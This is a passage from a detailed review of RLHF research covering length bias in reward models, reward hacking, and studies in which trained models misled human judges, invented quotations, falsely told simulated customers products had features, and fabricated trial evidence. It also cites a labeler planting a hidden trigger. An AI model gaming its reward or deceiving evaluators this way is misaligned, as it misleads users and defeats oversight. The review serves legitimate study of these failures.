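The θ terms measure how good the model and the baseline are in general, and the last term accounts for instructions that suit one of them better. φ measures how much length affects this model's comparisons, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function flattens, so an answer three standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets hardly more credit than one that is two longer. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

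Suppose a model's θ is 0.4 below that of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, its φ is 0.8, and one of its answers is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term then adds 0.61. Ignoring the instruction term, the model's predicted chance of winning is 55%, compared with 40% if the answers were the same length.

OpenAI had used much the same method in 2020 to estimate win rates for its summaries. Dubois and colleagues applied it to a model judge and a public leaderboard, where developers had a reason to exploit the bias toward longer answers. Several open models trained on preferences fell in the ranking, including one that averaged 2,616 characters and dropped eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters, rose twenty places.

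The correction also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Arena voters may themselves favor long answers.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting bad answers down to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Doing this with GPT-4's answers raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the score to 12.2%, with almost no effect on entries that weren't manipulated.

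The regression, like the length buckets of 2023, counts any real benefit of a longer answer as an effect of length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge assuming that people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

### Subtracting the length trend from rewards

A biased judge misranks finished models, but a biased reward changes what they learn. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, looked for a way to correct reward models without new labels or training. (This Huang is not the one who led the replications of OpenAI's work.) They treat each score as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length:

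$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(\text{length of }y)$$

They estimate b by scoring a large set of answers and fitting a smooth curve of score against length, then subtract the curve from each score. Suppose answers of about 500 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of about 2,000 characters score 2.2. After the subtraction, a short answer that scored 1.2 has +0.2 and a long one that scored 2.0 has −0.2, so the short answer ranks higher.

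The method assumes that quality is unrelated to length in the set as a whole, so it has the same weakness as the regression.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Across 33 reward models, a combined calibration for length raised the average result by 3.11 points. It first deducts 0.001 points per character from an answer's score, then removes any remaining trend between length and score. Four models got worse, by about a point at most. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Applying the same method to headings, lists and bold type raised the average result by 1.86 points, so length was not the only surface feature that reward models overvalued.

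Huang, Qiu and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. In one test with Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate was 41.0% with the original scores and 50.5% with calibrated ones. Deducting a fixed amount per character instead gave 48.4%, so a simpler method achieved most of the gain.

Lamparth and colleagues retested the calibration in 2026 with five reward models. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. When answers to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models scored shorter ones higher after calibration, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The length-controlled win rate rose with two reward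 models and fell with two others.

This can happen because different prompts call for different lengths. Suppose two answers to a factual question have 50 and 60 words and both score 1, while two answers to a request for a travel plan have 400 and 500 words and both score 5. The reward model shows no preference for length within either prompt, but a trend line through all four answers rises by about one point per 100 words. Subtracting that trend makes the 400-word plan score about a point higher than the 500-word one. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so a correction that looks right across prompts can bias the comparisons used in training.

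### How newer reward models treat padding

Fein and colleagues used padded mathematics answers to show that the bias had reversed in several newer reward models, and they measured how large the reversal was. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each model scored the correct answer above a wrong answer of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Correct answer, ordinary length | Correct answer, padded | Padded, after correction |
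|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, 2023 | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

To correct for verbosity, the group recorded the reward model's internal activations on padded and ordinary versions of correct answers. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction that represents verbosity, and the group removed that component from the activations before the model calculated its score. This restored much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the loss did not come mainly from mistakes introduced by the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the padded versions.

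The correction carried over to best-of-N selection on AlpacaEval prompts, with fresh examples from those prompts. The average within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five reward models. Fein and colleagues used different prompts and answers from those in the 2023 experiments, but their starting correlation of 0.10 was still far below the 0.55 to 0.72 found there.

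Other biases were easier to find in the newer models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the models favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction greatly reduced the penalty for hedging, but when it made reward models agree less with users who were wrong, it also made them agree less with users who were right.

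### Whether a length penalty moves the problem elsewhere

These biases are related to length because hedging takes extra words. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suspected that a policy penalized for length might learn to sound more certain. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 using GRPO and the Skywork Llama reward model from the table above. They deducted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

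| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions of fact | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The penalty did not change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, or the model's tendency to give in to a user who disagreed. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

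Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", meaning that the policy can no longer earn reward through length, so it exploits a related flaw. The drop in accuracy is large and well controlled. This explanation is less certain, because confidence rose by only 0.04, and a policy that has to write shorter answers may lose accuracy for other reasons, such as leaving out steps that help it recall a fact. The reward model already undervalued padded answers, at least in mathematics, so the penalty may have corrected a bias that was no longer there. All the runs used the same small policy and the same reward model.

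The same paper proves a more general point about testing. Its proof constructs four cases that differ only in the model that RLHF starts from. Any score calculated on a fixed set of answers is identical in all four, yet after training, the same correction succeeds in one case, shifts the bias in others, and simply lowers quality in another. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine what the trained policy writes, and measure other biases besides the one under correction. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported all of this. (Among them is Fein and colleagues' method, which several of the same researchers had developed.)

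### Making good answers pay for their length

A penalty can fail in a simpler way if a policy earns more by writing less than by writing well. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the study that saw Qwen3-8B's answers double in length, avoids this by multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it:

$$R'=\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the average length of answers to the same prompt. The reward R lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the reward model's score exceeds that of a reference answer. With the study's α of 0.33, halving an average-length answer raises the final reward from 0.68 to 0.77 if R is 0.9, but only from 0.075 to 0.086 if R is 0.1. A subtracted penalty would raise both rewards by the same amount, so the policy could increase its reward by writing short, useless text.

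The researchers chose α by testing how strong the penalty could be before a top-scoring answer of average length counted as worse than average. They trained two Qwen3 models against the Skywork Llama reward model, on prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each cell gives the score and the average length in tokens.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
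| Plain GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| GRPO with the rescaled reward | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| GRPO with the rescaled reward | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* is thus the clearest case of a correction that kept the benefits of RLHF. For the larger model, the extra thousand tokens per answer did not improve its score on either test. For the smaller one, plain GRPO even lowered the AlpacaEval score. But the study did not measure confidence or factual accuracy in its chat experiments, so it does not rule out the kind of side effect that Lamparth and colleagues found.

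### Length penalties in recent recipes

Amazon's open training recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model also penalizes length mainly in good answers. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put RLHF last of eight training stages because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit. They added the stage partly because answers had grown longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful. The penalty grows linearly for overlong answers but applies only if the reward model's score is positive.

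The prompts come from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, and an open Skywork reward model supplies all the scores. During this stage, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on its creative writing prompts. Chang and colleagues do not compare these results with a run without the length penalty, so the recipe shows that developers consider a penalty necessary but doesn't show how much it contributes.

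Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses lengthened quickly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. The reward model never reads that reasoning, so its bias toward long text cannot be the direct cause. A bonus for brevity, given only to good answers, cut verbosity by 30% without losing accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that verbosity still rose during reinforcement learning. Tightening and loosening the length penalties in cycles gave better accuracy than keeping them tight throughout.

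### Whether the 2023 finding still holds

Current reward models no longer show the simple preference for length that Singhal and colleagues found. The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested penalize padding in mathematics, and their scores for different answers to the same prompt are only weakly related to length.

Policies still write longer answers after training against some of these models. The Skywork Llama reward model gives padded mathematics solutions lower scores, yet training against it doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's chat answers. Reward models may score length differently in chat and in mathematics, or even a weak preference for length may be enough to produce longer answers when a policy optimizes against it for long. Preference data still favor longer answers, as they did when the older reward models learned that pattern. In a set of Chatbot Arena votes that Amazon examined,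 the preferred answers averaged 1,055 tokens and the rejected ones 624.

The 2023 finding that length accounts for most of RLHF's gain fits the Qwen3 results poorly, since the rescaled reward kept the whole gain on Arena-Hard with hardly any extra length in the larger model. However, Arena-Hard measures quality as rated by a model judge, while the 2023 percentages described the reward model's score.

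### Where a longer answer is better

Some tasks need long answers. When the Qwen3 researchers tried fixed limits on a reasoning model, a limit of 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.0% to 32.5%. On the easier MATH500, a limit of 8,000 tokens did not lower accuracy. Their own method, which compares each answer only with others to the same problem, reached 44.0% on AIME with about a third fewer tokens than plain GRPO. Even the hard problems therefore did not need answers as long as those that unrestricted training produced.

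Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for model and prompt. A length penalty on such conversations could therefore favor flattery, although they found no significant change in sycophancy in their own training experiment.

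Longer answers can also win after a correction for length. In *GIFT* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a new algorithm wrote 4,291 tokens per answer, compared with 2,203 with GRPO, even though the new algorithm divided the reward by the square root of the length. Its length-controlled win rate was 48.8%, compared with 35.3% for GRPO. The longer answers apparently had better content, if the regression can reliably compare answers of such different lengths.

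*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) distinguishes ordinary wordiness from written-out reasoning in small models that answer questions about images. The study comes from DatologyAI, a company that selects training data in a way meant to produce concise models. Ordinary wordiness did not improve accuracy in any of eight groups of skills. Models that wrote out their reasoning beat the company's concise models in four of the eight groups at 2 billion parameters, but in only one at 4 billion.

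## A study of RLHF misleading human judges, and its failed replication

A judge who favors long answers can at least see that an answer is long, but a wrong answer that looks right is harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that ordinary RLHF makes models better at writing such wrong answers. After training, people approved more of the models' work, although the models were right about as often as before.

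Three of the study's nine authors worked at Anthropic and the others at universities in China and the United States, so the study is partly a laboratory's criticism of its own method. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) read the study's code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect could come from bugs.

The worry that RLHF could teach models to mislead human judges predates both the study and its replication. In 2019, OpenAI's labelers had preferred copied summaries, and in 2023 a survey of RLHF's limitations had argued that models could learn to game human evaluation. Wen and colleagues wanted to test the idea on real people. They also wanted the misleading behavior to arise without being intended, whereas earlier experiments had prompted or trained models to deceive. They called the unintended kind "U-Sophistry".

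### The tasks and the rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two answer options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, where a solution counts as correct if it passes all of a problem's tests (34 on average).

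The group fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for reading and a DeepSeek model of the same size for programming. It then trained both with PPO, using CarperAI's trlX library. There were three experiments, each with its own reward:

| Experiment | What the reward favored |
|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | Answers and arguments like those that people in an earlier study had judged correct |
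| QuALITY, general reward model | Answers like those that Chatbot Arena voters had preferred |
| APPS | Programs that pass the two easiest tests for the problem |

The programming experiment is not strictly RLHF, because it used no reward model trained on people's preferences. Wen and colleagues chose the two-test rule to imitate how people check code. In a pilot study, their judges had mostly written a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between judges.

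For the evaluation, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers. They had the whole passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

### More approval without more correct answers

| | QuALITY, task-specific | QuALITY, general | APPS |
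|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accept as correct. According to the paper's abstract, it rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these figures are percentage points. On QuALITY, the reading test, judges accepted 41 of every 100 wrong answers before RLHF and 65 after it. The relative increases were 59% on QuALITY and 62% on APPS.

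Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise. They calculated each rate from roughly 100 questions, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for differences this large. After training with the task-specific reward, judges' error rate was above 50%, worse than random guessing.

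The judges weren't careless, since the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most judges in every experiment made more errors on the work of the model trained with RLHF, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

In one reading example, the question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model argued vaguely for the wrong option. Afterwards, it invented quotations with figures for the economic benefit in Britain and Australia, and a judge agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In a programming example, the program written after RLHF passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed the first test a judge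 wrote. Incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after RLHF, which made them harder to check by reading.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on true correctness, which a developer usually can't measure. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than PPO itself, caused the misleading behavior. The critics would agree, but they object to how imperfect the rewards were.

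### What the code left out

Chandna and colleagues had planned to extend the study by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they reran the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell, as in the original paper. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. Even before RLHF, the fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B 88.5% of the time, a bias its makers had not known about.

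When they looked for the cause, they found that the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. Suppose that one argument quotes the story accurately and another invents a quotation that sounds just as good. Without the story, the reward model can only use clues in the wording to score the accurate argument higher. PPO then reinforces whatever sounds convincing, and the policy can invent evidence without penalty.

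The policy, too, was missing most of the story, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. Given the full stories, GPT-4o chose the correct option more than 90% of the time. A policy with so little of the story can do little better than guess, which would explain the single repeated letter. It can still get more reward by producing more persuasive arguments for its guesses.

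The two faults reinforce each other. If the policy had been given the whole story, it could have learned to answer correctly, but a reward model without the story would have done little to reward correct answers. If the reward model alone had been given the story, it could have penalized invented evidence, but the policy would still have lacked the real evidence.

Wen and colleagues' reading model became more accurate when they rewarded true correctness, which complicates this account. If those runs used the same shortened stories, the policy must have learned from either the stories that still contained the answer or patterns in the answer options.

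The programming experiment had milder problems. The experiment's code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short, so the policy sometimes lacked the full requirements. It also limited programs to 384 tokens. A program cut off at that limit would probably fail its tests, so the limit favored dense code, which might account for some of the lost readability. The critics did not expect these limits to explain most of the effect on programming, and the limits do not explain why the programs passed the judges' tests so often. That happened because the reward consisted of simple tests like the ones that judges write.

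Chandna and colleagues slightly overstated the omission when they wrote that the paper mentions none of this. A table in its appendix lists what each reading model received, and the reward model's inputs don't include the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the list was abbreviated. The cut to 482 tokens was visible only in the code.

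A critique of RLHF is thus as sensitive to implementation details as the work it criticizes. The Hugging Face team had found that a sixfold difference in how far a policy moved came from the formula in an optimizer. Here a limit on input length helped determine whether the reading model could learn to answer correctly at all. Other researchers relied on the result before the critics published their findings. *The Policy Cliff*, a theoretical paper from July 2025, used it as "compelling" evidence that RLHF can push models into persuasive but false answers, citing the 9.4-point rise in approval alongside a 1.8-point fall in correctness.

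### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also told the policy to reason before choosing an answer, and the reward model to check the argument against the story. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the story.

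| Run | Policy sees | Reward model sees | Accuracy before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | Start of the story | No story | About 52% and 50% |
| Corrected, Llama 3.1 | Full story | Full story | 49% and 72% |
| Llama 3.1 without the correction | Start of the story | No story | Near chance throughout |

Guessing gives 50% on these questions, so the original model's accuracy was close to chance both before and after RLHF. Because the model had no access to the evidence, the finding that RLHF did not make it more correct is weak.

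Accuracy rose above 70% in the Llama 3.1 run with access to the story and stayed near chance in the run without it. Because the runs were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the missing text kept the original model from improving. The results also show that RLHF can make a model more accurate on the same task when the reward model has the information to recognize a correct answer.

The runs give less support to the critics' further claim that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking, by which they meant that reward rises while accuracy falls. The uncorrected Llama 3.1 run had the same missing text, yet its accuracy did not fall, so the newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered. The new prompts describe a fact checker that marks every quotation as verified or unverified, which discourages one of the original model's main tactics. The original fall in accuracy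 was also only 1.8 points, which is within the sampling error for 250 questions.

People can be misled even if accuracy does not fall. Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rises while correctness stays about the same, and a model whose reward increases while its accuracy stays near chance could still fit that description. Only a study with human judges could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the work. They argued that a policy that no longer exploits its reward model is unlikely to exploit people.

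They also did not rerun the QuALITY experiment with the task-specific reward model, which produced the headline figure of 24.1 points, even though that model had the same blind spot both in its own training and during PPO. For APPS, they measured only how much text the code cut off. Each long-context run took about three days on eight A100s, so their academic budget could not cover every experiment.

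The failed replication therefore removes most of the support for the claim that a *standard* RLHF setup produced the effect on reading questions. It does not undermine the human measurements, which showed that judges accepted more of that model's wrong answers, whatever the reason it had learned to write them.

### Whether the flaws were realistic

The critics contacted Wen and colleagues well before first posting their critique in December 2025. The two sides could not agree on what the experiments meant, and Wen and colleagues wrote a reply. They said they had designed the study with flawed rewards to create a "model organism", a failure produced on purpose so that researchers can examine it. They still considered the behavior unintended, because nobody had prompted the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such.

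They defended omitting the story by arguing that real annotators have no time to check a long article for every answer. This argument has some merit, since an adult takes around a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens and the study's own judges had three minutes. But those judges could still search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. In the earlier study, the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model also had help from verified quotations and, in some conditions, a debate between two models.

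The argument about busy annotators does not apply to the text withheld from the policy, because a person who asks a model about an article normally gives it the article. Wen and colleagues answered that cutting long inputs is common in training libraries such as trlX, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may have to do it. The setup could therefore occur in practice, but a developer who noticed that most training questions had become unanswerable would presumably fix the problem before training. The paper had described its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline", and few readers would have understood that to include withholding text needed to answer most of the questions.

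Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, in theory and in practice. The practical cases they have in mind are products trained on their own users' reactions, where sycophancy has appeared. They doubt only that the 2024 experiments show much about how strong the effect is when developers train on the judgments of paid annotators, who can have more time and better information than users.

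### Models that had the facts

Experiments at Princeton avoid one of the two faults, because the policy always has the relevant facts. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advises customers in a simulated shop. It can see a table of each product's features, with any unknown ones marked, while the customer sees at most the prices. A larger Llama model plays the customer and compares conversations as soon as they end, before finding out whether the purchase was good. As the chatbot trained on these comparisons, customers' satisfaction rose but the benefit to them fell. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

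The group's remedy was to simulate what happened after the purchase and collect the ratings then. It tested both versions on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

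People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Wen and colleagues had looked for this gap between approval and real quality, and it appeared in the human test with a model that could have told the truth. But the test did not include the untrained chatbot, so on its own it does not show that training made the advice worse.

The comparison with the starting model comes from a later paper by an overlapping group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers controlled what the chatbot knew about the feature that a customer wanted, and recorded how often it claimed that the cheapest product had it:

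| What the chatbot knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The table does not specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The group also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the same feature. These estimates still matched the facts better than its sales talk did, so training seems to have mainly changed what the model claimed.

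A language model acted as the judge in training, and the second paper reused the chatbots from the first, so the two are not independent confirmations. The shop also resembles user feedback, which the critics had already accepted as risky, more than careful annotation. But the judge's ignorance is an explicit part of the design, so nobody has to find it in the code. Together, the experiments show that a policy can learn to mislead judges who can't check its claims, even if it has the facts.

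In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues published *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, a test in which persuasion was the explicit goal. They had small Qwen3 models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model received a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims. The main reward was how far another model, acting as a juror, moved towards conviction. After 100 steps of GRPO against an initially skeptical juror, the prosecutors made more than six false claims about the evidence per trial, up from about one.

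Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from misrepresentation. Because the researchers asked for persuasion, the result is not evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It does show that fabrication can grow quickly when the reward measures only the listener's belief.

Unlike the shop chatbots, prosecutors from later in training were worse at recognizing invented claims when Wei and colleagues asked them whether the claims were true, even though the later inventions were more obvious. Some of the falsehoods therefore look like a loss of accuracy rather than calculated deception. Training the models to detect fabrication did not reliably make them more honest. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few clean examples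 and a penalty in the reward for misleading ones.

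## The 2023 survey of RLHF's limitations

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) listed misled judges among 23 problems with RLHF, a year before Wen and colleagues published their experiment on the subject. The survey's 32 authors, most of them at universities, reviewed more than 250 papers and ran no experiments of their own. They wanted to organize scattered criticisms and separate the problems that better engineering could solve from those it could not. They also proposed a list of details that companies should disclose. The survey appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

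In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) aim instead to explain how the method works and where research on it is heading, with more attention to robots and other control tasks than to language models. They cover theory and benchmarks, which Casper and colleagues leave out. They refer readers to Casper and colleagues for the method's failings and recommend that article to people who already know the basics.

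### How the survey divides the problems

The survey groups 23 problems by the steps of RLHF. Ten concern human feedback, five the reward model, six the policy, and two the training of the reward model and policy together. Casper and colleagues label 13 problems "tractable", meaning that better methods could deal with them within RLHF, and the other ten "fundamental", meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

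Many of the tractable problems concern the people who give feedback. Labelers may not be representative. Roughly half of those who worked on InstructGPT, for example, were Filipino or Bangladeshi. A malicious labeler could also plant a hidden trigger in the model by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. Casper and colleagues expect that selecting and checking labelers more carefully would help with both problems.

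Another tractable problem is that reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied. This is sometimes desirable. If an assistant is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, it should answer "probably" every time rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" once.

The two problems of joint training arise because the reward model and the policy depend on each other. If labelers rarely judge new answers, the policy starts producing kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained on, but if they judge new answers very often, much of their work is wasted. When all the feedback comes from the policy's own answers, features that the reward model scores too low gradually vanish from the data, so labelers can't correct the mistake.

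These are the ten fundamental problems, with the reasons given in the survey's appendix:

| Step | Problem | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People cannot judge hard tasks well | Human ability is limited, and models may exceed it |
| Feedback | Models can mislead their judges | People remain fallible, especially when training rewards a policy for exploiting their errors |
| Feedback | Quality costs more | Diverse, good examples, such as long conversations, take more effort |
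| Feedback | Richer kinds of feedback are less efficient | Detailed annotations take more effort |
| Reward model | A reward function represents one person's values poorly | Preferences depend on context that no model captures perfectly |
| Reward model | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | The problem affects AI alignment in general |
| Reward model | Reward models can generalize badly even from correct labels | A finite sample cannot cover every possible input |
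| Reward model | Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Any imperfection leaves something to exploit |
| Policy | Policies can fail in use even if all training rewards were correct | Real use always differs from training |
| Policy | Optimal agents tend to seek power | Power is useful for reaching other goals |

### Tasks that people cannot judge

Labelers make mistakes when they are tired or hurried, and better working conditions would reduce these mistakes. They also err when they see only part of the evidence, which a developer can fix by showing them the rest. Casper and colleagues call both problems tractable, but they argue that even a careful person with all the information and plenty of time would misjudge some answers, and that this will happen more often as models become more capable than the people judging them.

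Their main evidence comes from an OpenAI paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. According to the survey, evaluators in this work missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues also cite studies in which people overlooked security flaws in code written with an AI assistant and non-experts struggled to grade answers to difficult questions.

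The OpenAI experiment also suggests a remedy, which makes the label "fundamental" less certain. Labelers could read a model's critique before choosing between two summaries, without any change to the reward model or PPO. Saunders and colleagues present their results as a first step towards supervising tasks that people find hard to evaluate directly.

Casper and colleagues accept that AI assistance is useful but deny that it can be a complete solution, because someone must first make sure that the assisting model is aligned. They cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Saunders and colleagues found that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques omit. AI assistance therefore seems likely to let people judge more tasks, but not all of them.

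### Judges who can be misled

Casper and colleagues argue that a reward model learns what people approve of rather than what is good, so RLHF also rewards bad answers that people mistakenly approve of.

In 2017, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* described training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts from video. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

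Casper and colleagues use the same robot hand to illustrate a *tractable* problem, that labelers may not see everything relevant. The same deception can therefore count as tractable or fundamental, depending on whether the developer can supply the missing evidence. An invented quotation is tractable because a judge with a searchable copy of the source can catch it. The label "fundamental" fits a subtle mistake in a long argument, which a judge may miss even with the whole argument in view.

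The argument is stronger than the survey's evidence for it. Casper and colleagues claim that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, but the source they cite is a news article about Galactica, a Meta model trained on scientific text without RLHF. They also acknowledge that models flatter their users even before RLHF, and that it was unclear how much of this behavior RLHF causes. Wen and colleagues later ran an experiment to try to supply direct evidence.

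### What a comparison leaves out

Even when an honest evaluator compares two answers carefully, the comparison doesn't record how much better one is than the other. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator always recognizes one kind of answer, A, as worth 1. The evaluator recognizes another kind, B, as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merits in the other 60% and considers it worth 0. The evaluator therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, even though the evaluator's ratings of B average 4.

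When the two compete, the evaluator chooses B whenever its value is visible and A otherwise, so A wins 60% of comparisons. But B's average perceived value is

$$0.4\times 10+0.6\times 0=4$$

which is four times A's. In the survey's terms, comparisons favor the option with the higher median, which is 1 for A and 0 for B.

The loss function for reward models shows what a reward model would learn from these comparisons. If d is A's score minus B's, the average loss is

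$$\text{loss}(d)=-0.6\log\sigma(d)-0.4\log\sigma(-d)$$

Its slope is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6. This gives

$$d=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$$

The reward model therefore scores A 0.41 points above B. The calculation doesn't use the value of 10. If B were worth 1,000 whenever the evaluator noticed its merits, the gap would still be 0.41. If B were worth only 2 in those cases, its average would be 0.8 and A really would be better, but the comparisons would be the same.

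Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. The policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the SFT model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.05, as in OpenAI's summarization work, the best policy writes A about 3,300 times as often as B, since e^(ln 1.5/0.05) = 1.5^20. The average perceived value of the answers then falls from 2.5 to about 1. Training against the reward model makes the answers worse even though the reward model predicts the evaluator's choices perfectly.

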